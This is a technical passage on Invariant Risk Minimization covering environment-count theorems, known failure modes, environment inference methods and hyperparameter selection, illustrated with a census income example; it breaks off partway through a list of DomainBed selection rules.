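The gradients of any wrong predictor must point in more independent directions than the representation can discard, so that no wrong predictor satisfies the constraint. By Theorem 9, a representation of rank $r$ that elicits an invariant predictor across training environments that meet this condition also does so across all environments.

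The required number of environments comes from comparing dimensions. With $m$ environments, we can stack the vectors $q^e$ into an $m \times d$ matrix. The matrices to avoid are those of rank $d - r$ or less, and they form a set with $r(m - d + r)$ fewer dimensions than the space of all $m \times d$ matrices. The wrong predictors form a $d$-dimensional family, which will typically miss this set entirely if $d$ is smaller than that difference. We therefore need $r(m - d + r) > d$, which rearranges to $m > d - r + d/r$.

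Arjovsky and colleagues proved that with this many environments, almost every collection of input covariance matrices satisfies the condition. But "almost every" refers to matrices that can vary freely, and real regions may differ in only a few respects. In the worked example, the environments differ only in the noise variance $\sigma^2$. For a rule that uses only $X_1$, with a weight of $1 + t$ instead of 1, the vector $q^e$ equals $\sigma^2(t,\, t - 1)$. The vectors for different noise levels are therefore multiples of each other, so adding more noise levels never puts the environments in linear general position of degree 1.

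As a result, the feature $2X_1 - X_2$ passes the test without being invariant. It is uncorrelated with income at every noise level, so its best weight in training is always zero. In a region where $X_2$ is fixed at zero, the feature becomes $2X_1$ and its best weight is 0.5. IRM still finds the right rule in the worked example, because always predicting zero has a higher training error. The condition is therefore stronger than necessary in that example.

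### The count for US income data

*Entropic Projection Alignment*, by Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), is a study of adapting models to new places that gives the dimensions of the ACSIncome data. The ten original attributes become about 284 columns once every category, such as each occupation, has its own yes-or-no column. The data cover the 50 states and Puerto Rico, which makes 51 environments. The theorem is about numerical outcomes, so suppose the office predicts income itself, and suppose that ten directions in these columns are stable. The required number is

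$$284 - 10 + \frac{284}{10} = 302.4$$

The office would need 303 environments, about six times as many as there are. The assumption of ten stable directions is a guess, and the count depends heavily on it and on the coding of the columns:

| Input columns, $d$ | Stable directions, $r$ | Environments required |
|---|---|---|
| 284 | 10 | 303 |
| 284 | 100 | 187 |
| 284 | 235 | 51 |
| 55 | 10 | 51 |
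| 10 | 1 | 20 |

With all 284 columns, 51 environments are enough only if at least 235 directions are stable. Merging occupations and other categories until 55 columns remain would also make 51 environments enough, if ten stable directions survive the merging. Using the ten original attributes would never require more than 20 environments, but a linear rule would then have to treat an occupation code as a quantity, which makes no sense.

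The number of environments the theorem requires is sufficient but not necessary. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem "pessimistic" and observe that two environments are often enough. In the worked example, two suffice although the formula requires four, and Colored MNIST also has two training environments. They suspect that in such problems the average outcome given the features cannot match in two different environments unless the representation captures the causal relation. They tried but failed to state a version of general position for nonlinear models, so their explanation remains a conjecture supported by artificial data.

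They also argue that IRM should return an approximately invariant predictor when the stable relation holds only approximately, because its constraint depends smoothly on the covariances in the training data. ICP's tests, in contrast, either accept or reject a set of variables. The smoothness argument covers only small departures from the model and cannot make up for a shortage of environments.

### When too few environments guarantee failure

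Theorem 9 does not establish what happens below its count. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, answered that question for a simple model of classification. The outcome $y$ is 1 with probability $\eta$ and −1 otherwise. It comes with $d_c$ stable features and $d_e$ spurious ones:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

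The stable features $z_c$ have mean $\mu_c$ for one outcome and $-\mu_c$ for the other, with the same variance $\sigma_c^2$ in every environment. The mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ of the spurious features $z_e$ change between environments. The model's input is $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, where $f$ loses no information. The best invariant predictor is a logistic regression on $z_c$ alone, with coefficients $2\mu_c/\sigma_c^2$ and intercept $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$.

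For linear $f$ and $E$ training environments, the outcome depends on whether $E$ exceeds $d_e$:

- If $E > d_e$, then under mild conditions every linear representation that satisfies the constraint, with a classifier other than zero, ignores the spurious features completely. The best invariant predictor is the optimum of the IRM objective.
- If $E \leq d_e$ and the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features also satisfies the constraint. It has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor, so IRM prefers it.

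The reason is that spurious features can cancel out each other's variation. Suppose the outcome is whether a household is rich, and that rent and the value of the family car are both effects of being rich. In region A, rent has mean 1 for rich households and −1 for the others, while the car has means of 2 and −2. In region B the two are the other way round. All variances are 1, and given the outcome, the two features are independent. The best logistic weight on a feature is twice its mean divided by its variance:

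| Region | Weight on rent alone | Weight on car alone | Weight on rent plus car |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| C, where both means are 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each feature is unstable between A and B, but their sum has the same weight in both. IRM trained on A and B would therefore keep the sum, and its predictions would be too confident in C. Adding C to the training data shows that the sum is not invariant, and no other combination of rent and car works in all three regions.

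In general, a combination with coefficients $p$ passes when $p^\top \mu_e$ is the same multiple of $\sigma_e^2$ in every environment. Each environment adds one linear equation in $d_e$ unknowns. With at most $d_e$ independent equations there is a solution, and with more than $d_e$ there is generally none except zero. This reasoning does not hold for nonlinear $f$, and Rosenfeld and colleagues show that IRM can then fail in new environments that are not close enough to the training ones.

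If we treat all 274 remaining directions in the census data as spurious, this threshold is 275 environments, compared with 303 from Theorem 9. The lower number helps little, because in this model that many environments are also necessary. Rosenfeld and colleagues also criticise the earlier theorem for assuming a representation of rank $r$, because the IRM objective does not require the solution to have that rank.

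The number of columns may overstate the number of environments needed, which depends on how many independent ways the features' links with the outcome can change. The 51 environments could be plenty if local differences in living costs and a few other factors account for nearly all the variation between states, but they are far too few if every occupation and birthplace has its own local pattern. An office that does not know the causal structure will not know which case it is in. The model also holds the share of each outcome, $\eta$, constant across environments, which rules out label shift.

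### A guarantee for worst-environment risk

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, removed the assumption of linearity. They divide the inputs into $X_1$ and $X_2$ and consider every possible distribution in which the outcome given $X_1$ follows one fixed law. $X_2$ can behave in any way at all. They proved that for squared error, every solution of the two-level problem minimises worst-environment risk if four conditions hold:

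1. Every continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
2. The training environments together cover all values of $X_1$.
3. The representation has more dimensions than $X_1$.
4. The density of the outcome given $X_1$ is continuous.

For cross-entropy, the fourth condition is instead that at least two outcomes must be possible at every value of $X_1$. This is easy to accept for social data, where schooling and hours of work rarely determine a person's outcome. The user can meet the third condition by choosing a large enough representation. The second is demanding, but the office can partly check it by using the columns it believes to be stable to see whether the new region contains kinds of households that no training region has.

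The theorem depends mainly on its first condition, which assumes the step that was hard to prove. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that this condition does not hold in general. The known guarantees, from Peters and colleagues and from Arjovsky and colleagues, cover linear models, and nobody had found sufficient conditions for the broader setting. So the theorem shows that IRM has the right objective if the training environments already reveal every instability, but it doesn't give an office a way to tell whether they do.

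The theorem also uses a stricter definition of invariance than the 2019 paper. As in ICP, the whole distribution of the outcome given the features must be the same in every environment, so schooling does not qualify in the worked example. The theorem does not cover IRMv1, because Toyota and Fukumizu assume an exact solution of the two-level problem and because the usual form of IRMv1 reduces the representation to a single number, which cannot have more dimensions than $X_1$.

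Later work has not removed the need for diverse environments. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) studied the version of IRM that penalises the absolute size of the gradient. They write that this version cannot in general extend to new environments without further conditions, partly because the training environments are not diverse enough and partly because the penalty weight is fixed. They instead let a second network set the weight, training it to maximise the penalty while the main model is trained to minimise the total loss. This beat the fixed weight in most of their experiments. They proved that the training procedure converges and that its solutions are a kind of equilibrium between the two networks, but neither result implies that the equilibrium is the invariant predictor.

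### Choosing the environments

An office can create more environments by splitting its data further, but a larger number of similar and noisy environments may be worse than a few distinct ones. The records that Amoukou and colleagues describe span 2014 to 2018, so treating each state in each year as an environment would give 255. That is still fewer than 275, and the same state in two successive years is unlikely to add much new information. Splitting states into smaller areas can produce any number of environments, but leaves less data in each. The 1,664,500 ACSIncome records average about 32,600 per environment for 51 environments and about 5,500 for 303. With less data per environment, sampling noise can hide the small differences between gradients that the penalty relies on.

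Splitting a data set at random does not give IRM useful environments, because the two halves have the same distribution. The ERM rule is then optimal in both, so the constraint does not rule it out and IRM returns it. Shuffling before splitting also destroys information in the data. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, whose original digits came from different writers under different conditions. The standard version mixes the writers so that its training and test sets are similar.

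Splitting the data on a variable that the outcome affects does more damage, because it can reverse IRM's choice of predictor. In the worked example with $\sigma^2 = 10$, the households can be divided into those with above-average and below-average rent. Among households with average schooling, expected income is then about 2.4 above the overall average in the high-rent group and 2.4 below it in the low-rent group. The relation between schooling and income, which was stable before the split, now differs between the groups.

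The regression of income on schooling and rent together is the same in both groups, because rent determines the group and so the group adds no information about income once rent is known. IRM would therefore reject the rule based on schooling and accept the ERM rule, which puts 91% of its weight on rent.

The second half of this argument applies whenever the inputs determine the environment, regardless of which variables cause which. If an office includes a column for the state in the inputs and then uses states as environments, a sufficiently flexible model can satisfy the constraint by learning a separate rule for each state, without being invariant. The inputs should therefore exclude the variable that defines the environments and any columns that reveal it.

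These points also count against very fine geographic splits. People choose neighbourhoods partly by what they can afford, so neighbourhood, like rent, is partly an effect of income. The problem is probably smaller for states, although people also move between states for better-paid work.

### Inferring environments from unlabelled data

Sometimes the data have no place or date labels, perhaps because someone removed them for privacy. Several methods try to infer environments from the inputs and outcomes. A well-known one comes from Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, and goes by the paper's initials, EIIL. It has three steps:

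1. Train a reference model on the pooled data with ERM.
2. Keep that model fixed and give every training case a probability of belonging to the first of two environments. Adjust the probabilities to make the reference model's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the inferred environments, using IRM or another method that needs environment labels.

If ERM relies on a spurious feature, the split of the training data that makes the ERM model look least invariant should expose that feature. Creager and colleagues proved this for binary features when the reference model uses only the spurious one. The split that most violates invariance then puts cases where the feature agrees with the outcome in one environment and cases where it disagrees in the other. On Colored MNIST, the ERM model relies almost entirely on colour, so the inferred environments differ more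 sharply than the original ones, and IRM's test accuracy was higher with them. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the species, the method raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 18% relative to ordinary training. There the reference model used both bird and background, which the proof does not cover.

The inferred split depends on the outcome, which is normally a bad way to make environments. It does no harm on Colored MNIST because colour agrees with the label equally often for both labels and for every digit, so the split leaves the relation between shape and label intact. Survey data lack this symmetry, and a reference model for income would use schooling as well as rent, so an office could not assume that the split would isolate rent.

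Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that the difficulty is general. Their example has a yes-or-no outcome $Y$ and two yes-or-no features. In the pooled data, $X_1$ agrees with $Y$ in 75% of cases and $X_2$ agrees in 85%, independently of each other. Two different processes fit these data perfectly:

- $X_1$ is stable and agrees with $Y$ 75% of the time everywhere, while $X_2$ agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
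- $X_2$ is stable and agrees 85% of the time everywhere, while $X_1$ agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

With equal amounts of data from each environment, the pooled distributions are identical. A method given only the pooled data must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them. With environment labels, IRM can distinguish the two cases. The general theorem is that whenever the spurious features are related to the outcome, another process with different stable features generates the same pooled data.

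The first process is Colored MNIST, with $X_1$ as shape and $X_2$ as colour. Lin and colleagues built a second data set, MCOLOR, from the other process, so that colour is the stable feature and shape the spurious one. In both test environments the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. These are the test accuracies:

| Method | Uses environment labels | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
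|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the stable feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

The method "Learning from failures" gives more weight to cases a simple network gets wrong. Only IRM with the true labels did well on both data sets. EIIL matched it on Colored MNIST but did very poorly on MCOLOR, where the feature that ERM favours is the right one. EIIL therefore relies on the assumption that the stronger feature is spurious. This is true of rent in the income example, but an office without causal knowledge cannot confirm it. Lin and colleagues point out that other methods make similar assumptions, for example that spurious features differ more between clusters of cases than causal ones do.

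Their own method, ZIN, uses additional information instead. Each case comes with an auxiliary variable $Z$, such as the date or the longitude and latitude, and a function $\rho(Z)$ learns to divide the cases among $K$ environments. The user chooses $K$. The objective is

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi) - R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi)\Big]$$

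The first term is the ordinary error of a shared classifier $\omega$. Each bracket measures how much better a separate classifier $\omega_k$ would do in inferred environment $k$ with the same representation. Training chooses $\rho$ to divide the cases so that these gains are as large as possible, and the representation to reduce them to zero. Unlike EIIL, $\rho$ cannot sort cases directly by their outcomes, because its only input is $Z$.

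Lin and colleagues derived conditions on $Z$ that are sufficient for finding the stable features and, in a fairly general setting, necessary. In their experiments, the method did better than EIIL and about as well as IRM with the true environments. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) addresses the case without auxiliary information. Its method alternates between training a network that infers environments and training an invariant model, so that each improves the other. The inferred environments have the required properties if the data follow an assumed graphical model. The theorem of Lin and colleagues implies that some such assumption is unavoidable.

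A statistics office usually records both place and date, so it can use either as $Z$. ZIN could then merge states that behave alike or find a division within a state. The cautions about fine geography still apply, because coordinates precise enough to identify a neighbourhood would let $\rho$ sort households by income.

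## Cases in which IRM selects the wrong predictor

IRM can fail for reasons that need different remedies. In some cases the ideal objective would select the right predictor, but IRMv1's gradient penalty fails to rule out a wrong one, so a better penalty would help. In others the wrong predictor satisfies the ideal constraint, or violates it too slightly to detect with any realistic amount of data, and only different environments would rule it out. A large network can also memorise its training data, which makes the penalty close to zero whatever the network has learned.

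### What the gradient penalty misses

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced Colored MNIST to two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that can each be 1 or −1. The outcome $Y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. $X_1$ has the opposite sign to $Y$ in a share $\alpha$ of cases, which is the same in every environment. $X_2$ has the opposite sign to $Y$ in a share $\beta_e$ of cases, which differs between environments. In the income example, $Y$ could be whether a household is rich, $X_1$ whether its schooling is above average, and $X_2$ whether its rent is above average.

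Let $\alpha$ be 0.1, and let $\beta_e$ be 0.2 in the first training environment and 0.25 in the second. Schooling then predicts correctly in 90% of cases in every environment, while rent does so in 80% of cases in the first and 75% in the second. Schooling, the stable feature, is the better predictor in both training environments, so this looks like an easy problem for IRM.

For squared error, the predictor $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ has no penalty in environment $e$ when

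$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\,a\,b_e = w_1a + w_2b_e, \qquad a = 1 - 2\alpha, \quad b_e = 1 - 2\beta_e$$

Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves $2w_1w_2a = w_2$. One way to satisfy this is $w_2 = 0$, which gives the invariant predictor ($w_1 = a$) and the one that always predicts zero. The other way is

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}}$$

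When $a = 0.8$, the weights are 0.625 on schooling and ±0.331 on rent. Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, worked out this solution after Kamath and colleagues found the failure numerically.

The predictor with a positive weight on rent has a lower training error than the invariant one, so IRMv1 selects it when $\lambda$ is very large. The table gives half the mean squared error:

| Predictor | Weight on schooling | Weight on rent | Training, β = 0.2 | Training, β = 0.25 | New, β = 0.4 | New, β = 0.9 |
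|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.8 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.625 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM in the last column, but the predictions they list give 0.30. IRMv1 does worse than ERM in both new environments, including the milder one, where rent still predicts correctly in 60% of cases. Raising $\lambda$ makes IRMv1's predictions worse, because it increases the weight on rent from 0.25 to 0.33.

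Accuracy would not reveal any of this. ERM, ideal IRM and IRMv1 all give schooling the larger weight, so they make the same yes-or-no predictions and are right 90% of the time in every environment. What differs is the probabilities. For households with above-average schooling, they are:

| Rent | IRMv1's probability of being rich | Actual share, β = 0.2 | Actual share, β = 0.25 | Actual share, β = 0.9 |
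|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | 97.8% | 97.3% | 96.4% | 50.0% |
| Below average | 64.7% | 69.2% | 75.0% | 98.8% |

IRMv1's penalty tests only whether multiplying all predictions by a common factor would reduce the error. In both training environments, the predictions are slightly too high for high-rent households and too low for low-rent ones, and these errors cancel exactly in that test. A more flexible classifier could correct the 64.7% prediction for low-rent households separately, to 69.2% in one environment and 75.0% in the other. Because these corrections differ, no single classifier is optimal in both environments, so the ideal constraint rules the predictor out.

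Adding training environments does not help if they resemble the existing ones. IRMv1 fails to find the invariant predictor with any number of training environments whose $\beta_e$ is below 0.28, and would find it only if the average $\beta_e$ were between about 0.29 and 0.71.

The example requires a very reliable stable feature. The extra solutions exist only when $\alpha$ is below 0.146, which means the stable feature is right in more than 85% of cases. For cross-entropy, $\alpha$ must be below 0.077, which means more than 92% of cases. Colored MNIST avoids the problem because shape is right in only 75% of cases. Schooling is unlikely to predict income that well, so an office probably won't see this exact failure. But a model with more coefficients than environments generally has many other predictors with zero penalty, and some of them will use unstable features.

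The failure was weaker in neural networks. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks with random settings for each method on Colored MNIST. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on the test environment with the original error rates. With the rates from the counterexample, the two did about equally well, although IRMv1 should have done worse in theory. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer when the network processed colour and shape separately, especially in a version where colour was the stable feature.

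A user can check for this problem by grouping the training cases by predicted probability and comparing each group's actual outcome shares between environments. Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, judged versions of IRM in a similar way, because good accuracy in a new environment does not show how invariant the learned features are. The check needs a lot of data. With 1,000 households per environment, the gap between 69.2% and 75.0% is only about one standard error, and with 10,000 it is more than three.

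IRM's ideal objective selects the right predictor here with only two environments, so the error comes from the approximation. The example also falls outside the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, which assumes additive noise rather than flipped signs. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defends the penalised version by proving, under assumptions about the environments, that a solution whose penalty is at most $\epsilon$ lies within about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the one with the lowest worst-environment risk. Those assumptions cannot hold in the two-feature example, because the selected predictor has zero penalty and is still far from the best.

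### When the ideal constraint is not enough

Kamath and colleagues also found a case in which the ideal objective selects the wrong predictor. Two features can each be −1, 0 or 1. The average outcome given either feature alone is 0.3 times its value in every environment, but the relation that uses both features varies, so IRM must pick one. The first feature is 0 in a third of cases in every environment, and half the mean squared error of predicting from it is always 0.47. The second feature carries no information when it is 0, and the share of cases in which it is 0 can range from almost none to almost all. If that share is below a third in every training environment, IRM picks the second feature. In new environments where this feature is nearly always 0, half the mean squared error rises towards 0.5, which is what always predicting zero would give.

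The relation is the same in such a place, but the feature no longer distinguishes between cases, just as an occupation column wouldn't in a town where almost everyone has the same job. An office can notice this in advance because it has the inputs for the new region. Requiring the features and the outcome to have the same joint distribution everywhere would fix this example, but Kamath and colleagues point out that no representation can meet that requirement when the distribution of the outcome differs between environments, as the distribution of income does between regions.

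A representation can also satisfy the constraint without being invariant if it takes different values in different environments, because there are then no shared values at which to compare the environments. In *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a version of Colored MNIST to show this. One label makes up 90% of cases in one training environment and 10% in the other. A representation that revealed only the environment would therefore allow 90% accuracy in training, compared with 75% from shape. Colour indicates both the label and the environment, to a degree that Guo and colleagues could adjust. IRM's test accuracy fell sharply once colour matched its assigned label and environment in more than 75% of cases. Balancing the labels within each environment did not solve the problem.

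The same failure could occur with a rich region and a poor one if the model identifies the region from its mix of rents and occupations and predicts the regional average. To check for this, the office can train a second model to predict the region from the representation. If its predictions are nearly always right, the two regions' representations hardly overlap and the constraint has little effect. Guo and colleagues propose adding a penalty to IRM that makes the representations of cases with the same label overlap across environments.

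### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a more general result for nonlinear representations. In their model, the inputs can be any one-to-one function of the stable features $z_c$ and $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$, whose means are $\mu_e$ for one outcome and $-\mu_e$ for the other. The penalty uses the gradient with respect to every coefficient of the classifier, so the failure does not come from testing only a common multiplier. The theorem concerns predictors that nearly, but not exactly, satisfy the ideal constraint.

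The construction, with all the variances of the spurious features equal to 1, goes as follows:

1. Draw a ball around $\mu_e$ and around $-\mu_e$ for every training environment, with radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$ for some $\epsilon$ above 1. Cases typically lie about $\sqrt{d_e}$ from their mean, so the balls contain nearly all the training data.
2. For cases inside a ball, let the representation output only the stable features, with zeros in place of the spurious ones.
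3. For cases outside all the balls, let it output the stable and the spurious features.
4. Put a single classifier on top, with the correct coefficients for the stable features and the ERM coefficients for the spurious ones.

Inside the balls this predictor is the best invariant predictor, and outside them it is the ERM predictor. The share of training cases outside is at most

$$p = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big)$$

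and the penalty shrinks in proportion to $p^2$. If census data had 274 spurious directions and $\epsilon$ were 2, $p$ would be about $10^{-15}$. No survey would contain a single household that distinguished this predictor from the invariant one. The few cases outside the balls also slightly favour the false predictor, because ERM has the lower training error there.

Now take a new environment whose mean lies at least $(\sqrt{\epsilon} + \delta)\sqrt{d_e}$ from $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$ for every training environment. The false predictor matches ERM on all but a share $q$ of its cases, where

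$$q = \frac{2E}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\delta}\, e^{-\delta^2}$$

and $E$ is the number of training environments. If the links between the spurious features and the outcome reverse strongly enough, and the training environments are fairly similar, its error rate exceeds 97.5% minus $q$. The same construction also defeats methods that penalise differences in error between environments.

With 51 training environments and $\epsilon = 2$, a $\delta$ of 2.8 brings $q$ below 1%. The new mean must then be $4.2\sqrt{d_e}$ away, a typical shift of 4.2 standard deviations in every spurious feature. The proof is conservative, and a direct calculation for the same balls gives about 1.3 standard deviations. Even that is a large shift for census data, equal to 39 percentage points for a column that is true of 10% of households. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider such distances moderate, because environments drawn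 from a broad normal distribution would lie about that far apart. The distance seems large for two US states, so the result probably matters more for a move to a very different country.

The office cannot detect this failure from the training data, but it may find signs of it in the inputs from the new region. It can identify the new households unlike any in the training data and compare the IRM and ERM predictions for them. If the two models differ on familiar households but agree on these, the IRM model may be invariant only near its training data.

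One reply is that the theorem proves only that such a predictor exists, and training might not find it. The representation switches abruptly at the edge of each ball, whereas Toyota and Fukumizu's proof that IRM minimises worst-environment risk covers only continuous representations. But a smoothed version might behave much the same. A stronger reply is that the exact constraint excludes the false predictor, because outside the balls the relation between the spurious features and the outcome still differs between environments. Kamath and colleagues proved that for inputs with finitely many possible values, almost any two environments are enough for the ideal objective to identify every invariant predictor. Their proof assumes that the environments are an analytic function of some parameters, which is a strong form of smoothness. It also assumes unlimited data, so it does not help with a difference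 that would show up only once in $10^{15}$ households.

Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that if researchers added enough training environments to cover the whole range of possible ones, ERM or a method that minimises the largest training error should do just as well as IRM. In their simulations of the linear case with six spurious features, however, IRM matched ERM for up to about six environments and did far better with more environments when the spurious links reversed. But training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned $\lambda$ and the learning rate carefully.

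### Small samples and memorised data

All the failures so far can occur with unlimited data. In a finite sample, even the true invariant predictor has a small penalty, because chance makes the environments look slightly different. Kamath and colleagues showed this with three training environments in which $\alpha$ is 0.25 and $\beta_e$ is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With these rates, the exact multiplier test led to the invariant predictor. When they changed the rates by at most 0.005, as sampling might, the test led to the predictor that always outputs zero. IRMv1 was hardly affected at small values of $\lambda$, but above a certain value it switched abruptly to the zero predictor.

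A user would see the predictions collapse to a constant as $\lambda$ rises. The usual remedy is to tolerate a small violation of the invariance constraint and to increase $\lambda$ only as the sample grows. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues worked out how much data this relaxed version needs.

With large networks, the penalty can instead be too small. It is zero when a network reproduces numerical outcomes exactly, and with yes-or-no outcomes it approaches zero as the network becomes more confident. A case with score $z$ and predicted probability $p$ contributes $z(p - Y)$ to the gradient that the penalty squares. For a correctly classified case, the size of this contribution is 0.033 at a score of 5, 0.00045 at a score of 10 and 0.00000004 at a score of 20. Doubling all the scores from 10 to 20 therefore divides the squared gradient by about 100 million, which is more than any practical $\lambda$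 can offset. Once a network classifies every training case correctly, it can reduce both the error and the penalty just by enlarging its scores.

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved in *Malign Overfitting* that methods other than IRMv1 can fail too. They studied linear classifiers with one stable and one spurious signal, two training environments and many more input dimensions than cases. In some such problems, any method that classifies all the training cases correctly with a clear margin will, with probability at least 99%, produce a classifier with an error rate of 50% or more in some environment. An invariant classifier that fits all the data exists, but the data do not contain enough information to find it. A classifier that separates the cases must in effect be a weighted sum of them, and weights large enough to separate them also add in the spurious signal they share.

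In simulations with 800 cases from one environment and 100 from the other, IRMv1 and four other methods beat ERM when there were few dimensions. Their advantage shrank as the number of dimensions grew and the models began to fit every case, until IRMv1's results were almost identical to ERM's.

The warning signs are a training accuracy near 100% and a penalty near zero. A better test is to compute the penalty on held-out cases from the training environments, since a model that has only memorised its data will have a larger penalty there. Wald and colleagues recommend using held-out data in training too. Their method fits one classifier per environment on half the data, then uses the other half to find an invariant combination of those classifiers. They proved that it succeeds on the same problems where every method that fits all the data fails.

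A model is unlikely to memorise census data completely, because many households have the same recorded inputs but different outcomes, and no model can fit them all. A linear model fitted to 284 columns and over a million records is also far from the situation in the theorem. Memorisation is a greater risk for a large network trained on a small survey or on satellite images.

### Environments that are too similar

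Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) argue in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that the penalty can become uninformative well before a model fits its data perfectly. Suppose the training errors add up to at most $\delta$, and let $L$ be the maximum rate at which the gradient changes with the multiplier $w$. They prove that the squared gradient in every training environment is then at most $2L\delta$. If it were larger, one step of gradient descent on $w$ would reduce the error by more than $\delta$ and make it negative, which is impossible. A model that achieves a low training error with spurious features therefore also has a low penalty.

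The bound matters little for noisy outcomes like income, where the training error stays well above zero unless the model memorises the training data. But similar environments weaken the penalty even when the error is large. At the ERM solution, the gradients with respect to $w$ sum to zero over the training environments, so if the environments are nearly identical, each gradient is close to zero. In the worked example with schooling and rent, noise variances of 10 and 20 gave the ERM rule a total penalty of 0.687. With variances of 10 and 11, the penalty would be 0.013, and the $\lambda$ needed for the invariant rule to have the lower objective would rise from 41 to about 1,500.

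Yoshida and Slavakis tested the effect of similarity on artificial data with five causal and five anti-causal variables. Their environments differed in the spread of the causal variables and the noise in the anti-causal ones. These are the average squared errors in IRMv1's coefficients over three runs:

| Noise levels in training | Error on causal variables | Error on anti-causal variables |
|---|---|---|
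| 0.2 and 2 | 0.487 | 0.205 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.418 | 0.686 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 | 1.179 | 0.570 |

Errors grew as the two environments became more alike, and five similar environments gave larger errors than two very different ones. An error above 1 on the causal variables is worse than ignoring them. The results in the first row are uncertain, because the standard deviation between runs (0.840 for the causal variables) was larger than the average.

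Yoshida and Slavakis's evidence on large networks is less clear. On Colored MNIST, a network with 11.7 million parameters brought the IRMv1 penalty close to zero in the last 50 passes through the data, but its test accuracy was only 64.7%, while a predictor that used shape perfectly would reach 75%. A network with 0.3 million parameters did little better, at 65.7%, so size alone does not explain the shortfall. IRMv1 still did far better than ERM, which reached 30.9% with the large network. Yoshida and Slavakis chose the final models using data from the test environment, which an office could not do.

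Before using IRM, an office can check how similar its regions are by fitting an ordinary model to each one separately. If the coefficients differ by no more than sampling error, the penalty will have almost no effect, and adding more regions of the same kind will not change that. Yoshida and Slavakis still defend the idea of IRM and propose a penalty that also covers hypothetical environments more extreme than the observed ones. This penalty can exaggerate differences between the training regions, but it cannot reveal a kind of difference that does not appear among them.

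## Tuning IRM and comparing it with ordinary training

Even if its regions differ enough for the penalty to work, an office still has to choose the penalty weight λ, when to start applying the penalty and when to stop training. Published values of λ are little help unless the office knows what kind of shift it faces. Yoshida and Slavakis followed earlier work in setting λ to 1,000,000 for coloured images of digits and clothing, where a spurious correlation reverses, and to 1 for photographs and drawings, where mainly the style or source of the images changes.

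Validation data (cases set aside from training) can't be used to choose λ in the usual way, by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest error, if the data come from the training regions. ERM is the case λ = 0, and by definition it has the lowest average error in those regions, so with enough data any positive λ looks worse. In the worked example with schooling and rent, the total risk rises from 1.9 at λ = 0 to 28.5 at λ = 1,000,000. A positive λ can have a lower validation error than ERM only by chance or by reducing overfitting.

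Choosing when to stop training raises the same problem. IRMv1 training often begins with little or no penalty, so copies of the model saved early are essentially ERM models. An office that keeps the copy that is most accurate on its training regions may keep one from before the penalty took effect. Fixing the length of training in advance avoids this. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), for example, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues trained every model for 25,000 steps.

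### Three selection rules

Researchers long compared methods for new environments without saying how they had chosen the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. They built a test suite called DomainBed, which applies the same three rules to every method:

1. Set aside some cases from each training environment, pool them, and keep the model that is most accurate on them. This assumes that the new environment resembles the training ones.
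2. Hold out each training environment in turn, train on the others, and measure accuracy on the one held out. Keep the settings with the best average, then retrain on all the training environments. This assumes that the training and new environments come from the same population of environments.
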